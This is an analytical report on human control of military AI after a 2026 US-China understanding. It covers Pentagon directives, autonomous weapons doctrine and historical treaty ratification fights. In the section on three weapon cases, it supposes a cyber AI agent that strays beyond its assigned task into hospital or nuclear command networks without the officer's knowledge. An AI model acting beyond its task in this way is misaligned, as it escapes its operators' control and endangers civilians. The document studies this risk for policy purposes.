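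An official could therefore define "involved" as "exercising an appropriate level of human judgment", and every weapon that met the directive would also meet the Shenzhen understanding. Under that definition, an officer who understood a weapon, chose the area and switched it on would be involved in everything it attacked. Campaigners want the stricter standard of "meaningful human control", but that phrase also needs a definition. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed in September that the two countries define it together, because otherwise each could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. Even within the American debate, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

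The department can also revise the directive. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security ordered the department to do so within 90 days and to review the text every year after that. The update was therefore due in early September, more than two months before Shenzhen. There appears to be no public report that the department has issued it. If it is late, the drafters can still include what the presidents agreed. A version issued after Shenzhen that omitted the understanding would be much better evidence of the department's attitude than its silence in November.

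Officers also work from doctrine, which the public may never see. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine. NDTV reports that the doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that it says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A person who monitors a system is arguably still involved in its decisions. A completely autonomous system would break Bessent's rule on "any military decisions", and his other rule would allow it only for actions that were not major.

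The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and leaves commanders responsible for what their forces do. It came seven months before Shenzhen, so it cannot be a reaction to the understanding. But if the Joint Staff now considered amending the passage on autonomy, Chinese diplomats would have trouble finding out what it decided, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

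Directive 3000.09 requires two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins, and senior officials to review it again before the military fields it. Several classes of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships. For the rest, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review. Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons through 2029, which give American legislators, but not the Chinese government, some view of the process.

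In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encourages officials to remove obstacles and judges moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The strategy also sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor a leaders' understanding is a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive the directive's senior review.

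A department can speed up approvals without granting a waiver. A memorandum on weapons against drones, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, explain any refusal in writing and generally finish legal reviews within ten days. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law, and bases under threat from drones have good reason to want quick answers. But it makes approving a weapon easier than refusing it, even for an official who doubts that the weapon leaves enough room for human judgment.

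On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* says he wanted to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The day after the announcement, the army ordered faster fielding of systems including autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems, by fiscal year 2028.

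A week before Hegseth's speech, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected calls to slow AI development. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", he said, according to MeriTalk. Both men spoke before Shenzhen, so neither was responding to the understanding. Stanley's objection was to restraint by one side only, so he could consistently support a limit that also bound China, provided he believed China would comply.

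Work on the Autonomous Warfare Command has continued since the summit. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a memorandum of 30 November, the command's mission has been approved and it should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of this conflicts with the understanding, because a command can buy autonomous machines and still keep people in charge of them.

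But purchases can make a strict reading expensive later. Suppose a force flies 1,000 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The drones would send 100 requests for approval a minute. An operator who takes 30 seconds over each request can handle two a minute, so the force needs 50 operators at a time, and unjammed radio links. If it hired and trained on the assumption that one operator supervises 100 drones, it has only ten. A president who then insisted on human approval for every strike would have to ground most of the drones or pay for many more operators, and the generals could truthfully say the demand had come too late.

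### An interceptor, a loitering munition and a cyber agent

Once the crew switches a warship's missile defence to automatic mode, it fires at whatever its software classifies as an incoming missile, because a person would often be too slow. If a sailor is watching and can stop it, a human is arguably involved in its decisions. If "involved" meant approving each shot, the Shenzhen understanding would rule out a method of defence that navies have used for decades, and it is hard to believe that either president intended this. Firing at one missile is also unlikely to count as a major military action.

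A loitering munition circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some models need an operator to approve the target, while others select it automatically. One munition attacking a truck is a minor event, but a thousand launched on the same night would be a major military action on any sensible reading. Bessent's words would not stop a department from examining each munition separately and concluding that none of them was involved in anything major.

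Cyber agents are the hardest case. An officer might tell an AI system to get into an enemy's logistics network and leave it to work out hundreds of steps by itself. The agent may enter a hospital's computers or a military command system without the officer's knowledge, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether the action will be major. Directive 3000.09 does not help, because it excludes cyber capabilities. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has proposed that only humans have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Her rule would govern the start of an attack, but would not solve the problem of an agent that strays into such a system from elsewhere.

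The table shows how a department might judge each case.

| Wording | Ship's interceptor, with crew watching | Loitering munition that chooses its own targets | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, even if it enters a nuclear command network |
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Complies if watching counts | Complies only if launching it counts | Complies only if giving it the task counts |
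| AI not autonomous for "major military actions" | Probably not covered | Depends on whether one counts each weapon or the whole attack | Depends on effects that the officer may not foresee |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Complies | Complies if a person orders the attack | Complies if a person starts it |
| Xinhua: AI under human control | Complies if the crew can switch it off | Doubtful once it is out of contact | Doubtful once it acts beyond its task |
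| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed, without senior review | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Not covered |

The Lima statement covers none of the three cases. Of the other wordings, the one about launching a major operation is the easiest to satisfy, because in each case it only requires an officer to give an order at the start. A department that wanted to change as little as possible would choose that wording, and it could quote Bessent in support.

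### American landmine policy since 2014

The Shenzhen understanding is too recent to have a record. American policy on anti-personnel landmines is a longer-running example of a commitment that rests on directives. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty that bans these mines, so a new administration could change the policy by itself.

In 2014 the Obama administration said that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, would not use them outside the Korean Peninsula, and would destroy stocks not needed there. The exception for Korea addressed the armed forces' strongest objection. In January 2020 the Trump White House cancelled the presidential directive behind this policy. The Pentagon had reviewed the limits and judged them a severe disadvantage for American troops. Its replacement policy let senior commanders use mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances,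 provided the mines could destroy or deactivate themselves. The Biden administration restored most of the earlier limits in June 2022, again with the exception for Korea. In December 2025, while several European states were leaving the mine ban treaty, the press reported that Hegseth had signed a memorandum reversing the Biden policy and had ordered a new policy within 90 days that would end the geographical limits.

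These were changes of government policy, and there is no sign that the armed forces defied a president, but the department supplied the military argument for the 2020 reversal and wrote the rules that followed. The 2014 policy promised to destroy part of a stockpile of about three million mines, but the forces kept enough for a later administration to make them available again with little more than a signed order. A defence department that agreed to stop using an AI targeting system but kept the software could start using it again at least as quickly.

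The comparison with Shenzhen is imperfect because no other government had given anything in return for the American limits on mines. If Washington quietly dropped the Shenzhen understanding and Beijing found out, China could drop it too. That gives an administration a reason to keep its word that didn't exist with landmines, though the reason is weaker if neither side can see what the other's forces are doing.

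### The 2026 dispute over limits in AI contracts

In early 2026 the Pentagon publicly fought outside limits on its use of AI, in a dispute over a contract with an American company rather than an international agreement. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, insisted that the armed forces not use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only frontier model operating on the department's classified systems, according to Dawn. When the company refused to give way, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hours later Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, but gave the Pentagon six months to switch.

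The department argued that it would use the model only for lawful purposes, and that a private company should not set military policy beyond what the law requires. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. The department has a strong argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can hold a supplier's managers to account for a lost battle. However, little law deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies, but Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so a promise to obey the law leaves the department free to decide most of the issues that worried Anthropic.

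Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In June, after the dispute, the Pentagon official who spoke to Bloomberg said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that was also true in February, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have restricted the forces little at the time. The department may have objected mainly to a company having a veto. In that case, it would have less reason to resist a limit set by the president. Or it may have wanted to keep the option of autonomous weapons open, as the April targeting doctrine suggests. It would then dislike the same limit from anyone. The department may also have had both motives.

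Congress could meet the department's objection by writing a limit into law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in military uses of AI, but according to Frudd, they had not passed by late November. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a committee-level step toward such a limit.

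## Military opposition before a treaty takes effect

A president who wants a limit on military AI to bind his successors can put it in a treaty, but he then needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate vote gives military leaders their strongest lawful influence over an agreement. Before signature they advise the president in private, and he can overrule them. After ratification they have to comply. Between signature and ratification, senators ask for their views at hearings, and few senators know enough about weapons to contradict them. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop the treaty. Changing the text would mean renegotiating with the other government, so a president who is short of votes usually wins them with domestic concessions, often by funding weapons that the treaty does not limit. The state's duty not to undermine a treaty it has signed does not stop a general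 from advising the Senate to reject it.

Military leaders used this influence in very different ways in four American cases.

| Treaty | Position of the armed forces | What they obtained | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Warfare Service against, War Department in favour | Half a century without a treaty limit on using gas | No vote in 1926; approved in 1974 |
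| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | Most naval officers against | Almost nothing | Passed 58 to 9 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Joint Chiefs in favour, on conditions | Four safeguards | Passed 80 to 19 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs in favour | Updated safeguards | Failed in 1999, 48 to 51 |

### The Chemical Warfare Service and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the protocol did not itself stop states from acquiring or storing these weapons. The United States could therefore have ratified it and kept all its gas. The army's Chemical Warfare Service opposed the protocol anyway, presumably because a service that prepares for gas warfare has trouble defending its budget once the government has renounced using gas.

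In 1922 the Senate unanimously approved a treaty with nearly the same ban on gas as the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines. *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) attributes the Senate's different response to the two agreements largely to the effort made to win support for them. In 1922 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had a senator on the delegation and an advisory committee of prominent citizens, including General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France. His successor, Frank Kellogg, took neither precaution in 1925, and nobody stopped the Chemical Warfare Service from organising the opposition. It enlisted veterans' organisations, the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society. Seven weeks after the signing, more than a thousand of the society's members met in Los Angeles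 and declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

The opponents argued that gas was humane. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, they often said that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties. Those figures cover only soldiers and the gases used in one war. Pershing, who wrote to the Senate in favour of ratification, feared a future gas that would kill instantly and might poison whole civilian populations. Meselson, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, finds that the protocol's supporters in the Senate seemed unprepared to challenge the casualty figures, and mostly offered assurances that the War Department was on their side. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, William Borah, withdrew the protocol in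 December 1926, presumably because he lacked the votes.

The lobbying may not fully explain the treaty's failure. Benjamin Cohen, an American diplomat, said in 1952 that the country had been retreating into isolationism and feared any treaty that came from Geneva, the seat of the League of Nations. *Chemical conflict*, from University of Illinois Press, presents the historian Thomas Faith's view that the service's publicity, which included false claims that gas could cure respiratory ailments, was mostly ignored. However, the service needed only a little more than a third of the Senate to block the treaty, and the government had left its lobbying unopposed.

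By the time the Senate took up the protocol again, the dispute was about tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam. President Richard Nixon resubmitted the protocol in 1970 on the understanding that it covered neither, but the Foreign Relations Committee refused to accept this. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* describes how the Ford administration ended the deadlock in 1974. The administration still held that the protocol covered neither, but it renounced the first use of both as national policy, with exceptions the military could accept, such as clearing vegetation around bases and rescuing downed aircrew. The Senate then approved the protocol unanimously, and Ford ratified it in January 1975.

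The delay did less harm than it might have. Officials considered using gas against Japanese forces in 1945, but the Joint Chiefs never recommended it to the president. Bunn thinks military men's distaste for gas probably played a major role.

### The admirals and the London Naval Treaty

In 1930 a much larger part of a service opposed a treaty and lost. The London Naval Treaty extended earlier limits on battleships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and allowed Japan about seven tons of such ships for every ten American ones. Under the Washington Treaty of 1922 the ratio for battleships had been ten to six. Most American naval officers believed that the new ratio would leave the fleet too weak for a war in the western Pacific, according to Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966), and many of them testified against the treaty. (In Japan, the same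 treaty set the navy against the government with far graver results.)

Senators who agreed with the officers proposed reservations. One would have declared that the United States could build heavy cruisers regardless of the treaty's limit on them. This would have wrecked the agreement, which was probably the intention. The Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9, and opponents would have needed 23 of the 67 votes to block it.

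The Senate's scrutiny exposed one loophole. Several admirals said that the treaty would let the navy replace an old light cruiser with a heavy one. The American, British and Japanese governments then exchanged notes to rule this out. The other governments benefited from learning how American officers interpreted the text before the treaty took effect, instead of discovering it years later from American shipbuilding.

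The navy got almost nothing in return for the ratio. Senator David Walsh wanted the United States to declare that by 1936 it would build every ton the treaty allowed, but the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The navy asked for a five-year building programme that autumn, and Congress adjourned without passing even a reduced version of its first year. President Herbert Hoover regarded the treaty as a step towards disarmament and did not want to fill its quotas. In September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that no wars were in sight.

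Andrade argues that the officers misjudged the treaty, which held Britain and Japan back but left the United States room to expand. Congress declined to use that room. If he is right, the navy was hurt more by its budget than by the ratio. Hoover had the votes without the navy's help, so he could ignore its objections and had no reason to offer concessions for its support.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963

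The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper of 12 August 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) set three conditions for accepting such a treaty: the Soviet Union must have no important technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty, successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and withdrawal must be easy. A treaty that failed either of the first two conditions had to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

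By the Chiefs' own account, the treaty fell short. They thought the Soviet Union was probably ahead in very powerful weapons and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. They were less worried about cheating, and they considered 90 days' notice of withdrawal satisfactory. They supported the treaty because they hoped it would divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Generals have no special authority on such diplomatic judgements, and a chairman who wanted to defeat the treaty could have told the Senate only about the Soviet lead.

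The Chiefs' support depended on four safeguards. The government would run a "comprehensive, aggressive" programme of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that a treaty would cause "euphoria in the West" and that their country and its allies would stop spending on defence, and the safeguards committed the government to continue that spending.

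The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls the safeguards key to ratification. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, testified for the treaty. The Senate debated it on the floor for almost three weeks, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds of the 99 votes, or 66, so the treaty would have failed if 15 senators had changed sides. The Joint Chiefs could quite plausibly have moved that many, though nobody can know.

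Whether the concessions were too great depends on what the treaty was for. As the National Security Archive explains, it addressed radioactive fallout, and underground tests release much less of it. But the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons, since the United States kept testing underground until 1992.

### The chairman's support in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have stopped underground tests too. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996. According to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, he had settled on new safeguards in August 1995, including a programme to maintain the weapons without exploding them. He also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his officials could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported ratification.

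In 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty got 48 of the 67 Senate votes it needed, a result that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* contrasts with the 1963 vote. The debate was partly about whether the weapons would remain reliable without tests. General Shelton could say what the military needed a warhead to do, but his endorsement could not settle whether an old one would still do it, which was a question for physicists. Party also mattered much more than in 1963, when 83 per cent of the Democrats who voted and 76 per cent of the Republicans supported the earlier treaty. In 1999 all the Democrats who voted supported the ban, but 7 per cent of the Republicans did.

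A treaty can therefore fail despite military support, as in 1999, or take effect despite military opposition, as in 1930. But military leaders also influence what goes into a treaty, and Senate votes don't capture that influence. Presidents often know before they sign what the Joint Chiefs will refuse, and leave it out. In the talks that led to the 1972 strategic arms agreements (SALT I), the Nixon administration did not pursue a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, partly because the Chiefs would not have supported one.

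### Why dovish presidents pay more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why some presidents have to pay much more than others for a treaty. They built a mathematical model of ratification and compared it with two pairs of treaties. In the model, each politician gets the following benefit from military spending:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international strength compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

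Suppose the country spends 20 per cent and its rival 10 per cent. A hawk with a g of 0.9 prefers current spending, but would cut it to about 16 per cent if the rival halved its own. A dove with a g of 0.4 would prefer to spend 10 per cent even if the rival cut nothing. If the hawk signs a treaty, senators can infer that he expects the rival to comply, but they learn nothing if the dove signs, because he might have done so without expecting compliance.

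The dovish president therefore needs someone to vouch for the treaty, ideally a senator who knows as much as he does and is more hawkish than the senator with the deciding vote. That specialist can demand a concession in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't restrict. In the model, colleagues still heed the endorsement when they know about the concession, because they can see how large it is and the specialist would demand a larger one to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

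The first pair of cases is SALT I, which Nixon signed in 1972, and SALT II, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. Nixon gave the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved each of the two SALT I agreements by 88 to 2. Carter won over the Joint Chiefs fairly easily, but Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year instead of 3. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of around 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

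The second pair is the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START of 2010. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to none, and George W. Bush conceded very little to get it through. For New START, Barack Obama offered $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, later raised to $85 billion over ten years. Senator Jon Kyl, whom he had courted for more than a year, opposed the treaty anyway. Obama kept the offer open and secured the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

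The cases fit the theory reasonably well, but four treaties cannot establish it. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010 than when the Republican presidents sought approval, and the parties were further apart in 2010 than in 2002. Kreps and colleagues concede that a hawk and a partisan who wants the president to fail behave identically in their model. Nunn also fits the theory poorly, since their measure places him slightly to the left of the deciding senator. They treat the Joint Chiefs' backing as necessary but not always sufficient and leave the Chiefs out of the model, so the model explains the concessions a president makes beyond any the Chiefs have already obtained.

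The model also assumes that the treaty and the concession offered for supporting it either both happen or both fail. In practice, a defence establishment that accepts a limit in exchange for a weapons programme may keep the programme after the limit ends. New START has since expired, but the modernisation that helped to secure its approval continues.

Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to raise the price for Democratic presidents and to tempt them to make executive agreements instead.

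### Safeguards for a limit on AI

If a president signed a treaty capping AI training at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Joint Chiefs could ask for safeguards like those of 1963. No such bargain over AI appears to exist yet, but those safeguards have fairly direct equivalents for AI.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Equivalent under a training limit | Main danger to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | Protected research on defence | It produces the models that the treaty was meant to prevent |
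| Modern laboratories | Staff and computing capacity that the forces keep | Other parties cannot tell what the computers are doing |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | Chips, data and software ready for a larger run | Each side fears that the other will resume first |
| Better detection of violations | Intelligence on foreign data centres | Little, unless secrecy rules keep inspectors out |

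Better detection is the easiest safeguard to grant, because it helps both the forces and the treaty. Protected research is harder to grant, because a model that finds flaws in the Pentagon's software for engineers to repair could find similar flaws in China's. If the safeguard lets the forces train defensive models above the ceiling, the treaty no longer prevents much. If it keeps those models below the ceiling, the limit survives for a while, but research can still weaken it. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model trained at the ceiling in three years would match one that takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The negotiators would have to lower the ceiling over time, and the Chiefs could ask for new concessions each time.

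The armed forces need computers to run the models they already have, but the computers they keep also determine how fast they could break out of the treaty. A reserve of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If withdrawal took 90 days' notice, as under the 1963 treaty, the other side would have about four months before the first forbidden model was ready. That might be enough time to respond if it had its own reserve, but much too little if it had dismantled its computers. Each general staff would therefore insist on a reserve because the other had one. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs similarly worried that the Soviets would leave the treaty abruptly and begin a long series of atmospheric tests.

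A reserve like this need not defeat the treaty's purpose if inspectors can confirm that nobody is training on it and the notice period gives the other parties enough time to react. Without inspections, the reserve would be hard to distinguish from preparation for a violation.

Letting the armed forces stay ready to resume a banned activity is a much worse concession when the treaty limits autonomous weapons. A drone that needs an operator's approval for each strike may carry software that would let it strike without approval. If the forces may keep that software on board but switched off, an inspector will find the drone in compliance even the day before they switch it back on. Keeping the software in a laboratory, with a delay before anyone could install it, would give the forces some insurance and the other side some warning. A president short of votes for the treaty would be tempted to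 let the forces keep the software on board, because that requires no extra spending.

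## The Japanese navy and the naval limits of 1922 to 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 took effect in both Japan and the United States over the objections of officers who planned for a war in the Pacific. The American officers had little further say once the Senate had voted, but the Japanese officers kept opposing the treaty, and within about four years their government had adopted their view as policy. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

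Two bodies ran the Japanese navy. The Navy Ministry handled money, ships and personnel, and the navy minister, an admiral, sat in the cabinet. The Naval General Staff planned for war, and its chief reported directly to the emperor, bypassing the prime minister and the Diet, Japan's parliament. This independence rested on Article 11 of the 1889 constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and on the custom that the chiefs of staff advised him on it without the cabinet. Article 12 let him fix the size of the forces, but the constitution did not say clearly whose advice he should take on that, so a treaty limiting warships raised the question.

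Historians call the officers who accepted the naval limits the treaty faction and their opponents the fleet faction. The treaty faction was strongest in the ministry and the fleet faction on the General Staff and at sea, though the division was never exact. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, for example, Japan's delegates, led by Admiral Saitō Makoto, were ready to accept 65 per cent of American strength in cruisers and destroyers, but the vice-minister of the navy, Ōsumi Mineo, ordered them to withdraw the offer.

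### The case for 70 per cent

From 1907 the navy's planners wanted a fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as the American one. *From Washington to London* (Asada, 1994) reconstructs their reasoning from Japanese naval records. They assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. An American fleet of 100 ships would be 67 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet of 60, enough by this reasoning for an offensive to succeed, but only 43 per cent stronger than a fleet of 70.

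American planners used much the same arithmetic, and Japanese intelligence concluded that they also thought they needed a three-to-two superiority. At Geneva, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that 70 per cent was out of the question because it would destroy the naval balance. No ratio could have satisfied both navies, because any figure that protected Japan from attack also prevented the American fleet from fighting its way to the Philippines, which the United States then governed.

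The staff's second argument was that the United States could build warships very quickly once a war began, so Japan needed a relatively large fleet in peacetime and an early, decisive battle. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister from 1915 to 1923, concluded from the same facts that Japan gained more than the United States did from a treaty that prevented a building race, because Japan could not win one. A naval committee agreed with him in 1928, at least about battleships. The race that eventually followed also supports his view, since Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act in July 1940.

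Some Japanese officers also doubted that the American fleet would rush across the Pacific at the start of a war. If it waited until it had built up an overwhelming force, the peacetime ratio would make no difference.

### The two Katōs at Washington

When the United States invited the naval powers to Washington in 1921, Prime Minister Hara Kei chose his navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, to lead the Japanese delegation because he believed no civilian could restrain the navy. A naval committee had resolved that July that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent of American naval strength. Katō ignored the resolution and accepted an American proposal that set capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at a ratio of ten for the United States, ten for Britain and six for Japan. In return he obtained a freeze on fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which he thought would matter more in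 a Pacific war than a slightly higher ratio.

The navy minister's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), disagreed with him completely. He held that Japan was entitled to full equality and that 70 per cent was already a concession. He had his dissent telegraphed to the General Staff behind the minister's back, but it had no effect because the minister had already secured the government's approval through his own channel. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji was in tears and shouted, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) lists the navy minister among Japan's representatives with full powers, so a serving admiral had bound Japan to the ratio.

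Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922. He had hoped to open the post of navy minister to civilians and to place the General Staff firmly under the ministry, but he was already ill with cancer and died in August 1923 without doing either. Six months before his death, the army and navy staffs agreed on a new national defence policy that called a clash with the United States inevitable "sooner or later". They consulted him only after settling it between themselves, and he reluctantly consented. Katō had accepted the ratio mainly to avoid such a war, but Japan went on observing it under a defence policy that treated the war as inevitable.

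Katō Kanji commanded the fleet from December 1926 and tried to make up for the ships Japan lacked under the treaty limits with relentless night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided in the dark, causing 120 casualties. He told his commanders to drill even harder, as the navy had done since it accepted the ratio.

### What Japan asked for and got in London

Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet wanted the London conference of 1930 to extend the limits to smaller warships, because it was cutting public spending and hoped for good relations with Britain and the United States. But on 26 November 1929 it adopted the navy's demands, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. In March 1930 Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out the compromise that became the treaty.

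| Class of ship | United States, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share | Japan's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% | 70% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% | 70% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% | None separately |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% | None separately |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% | 78,000 tons |
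| All classes limited in 1930 | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% | 70% |

Japan's total fell short of its demand by 1,290 tons, less than the tonnage of one large destroyer. But the staff cared more about heavy cruisers and submarines than about the total, because it planned to use them to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. Equality with the United States in submarines did not make up for losing a third of the tonnage the staff wanted, since submarines were not meant to fight other submarines. Even Vice-Admiral Sakonji Seizō, the chief naval adviser in London and a supporter of naval limits, opposed the compromise for this reason.

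The United States promised not to complete three of its eighteen heavy cruisers while the treaty lasted, so until 1936 Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage rather than 60 per cent. The staff could reply that the Americans would finish the three ships soon afterwards and treat 60 per cent as the starting point for the next treaty.

The navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, a delegate in London, joined the civilian delegates on 14 March in asking Tokyo to accept the terms, but by 26 March he was urging the government to hold out even if the conference broke up. Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who was also acting as navy minister in Takarabe's absence, had heard Katō Kanji, now chief of the General Staff, argue against the terms for more than an hour. On 27 March Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude the treaty quickly. The cabinet then approved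 the terms. Vice-Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin attended and reported the navy's objections but had no vote. Takarabe and the other delegates signed on 22 April.

### The charge of usurping supreme command

Katō Kanji appealed to the emperor to block the treaty. He and his supporters claimed that the cabinet had usurped the right of supreme command by settling the size of the fleet against the chief of staff's advice. The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, took up the charge in the Diet. Its leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was thus defending a restriction on the kind of cabinet he hoped to lead. In May a naval staff officer, Lieutenant-Commander Kusakari, killed himself in protest at the treaty, according to the United Press Association's *The Naval Pact*.

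Naval officers disagreed about who had the power to decide the size of the fleet. Rear-Admiral Hori Teikichi, head of the ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, considered it a political question for the government because it depended on the budget. Yamanashi thought the ministry and the staff had to agree on it. Katō Kanji's claim amounted to a veto. Yamanashi's view gave Katō some support if Katō had really refused the compromise, but the National Diet Library notes that at one point people believed he had accepted it.

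The government had also accepted a figure below the staff's at Washington, but an admiral made that decision. In 1930 the decision was made by a civilian who was temporarily holding an admiral's post. The Taranaki Daily News' *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930), a press report from Tokyo, described the cabinet's action as the most important step so far in breaking the political domination of the army and navy.

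The treaty still needed ratification, and two bodies had to examine it first. One was the Supreme Military Council, in which senior officers advised the emperor. On 11 June Katō Kanji left the General Staff and became a military councillor, so he could continue to oppose the treaty from inside the council. In its reply to the emperor on 23 July, the council stated that the navy opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936. The emperor had expected this, and had tried and failed to get an assurance that the navy would not commit Japan to a position before the next conference.

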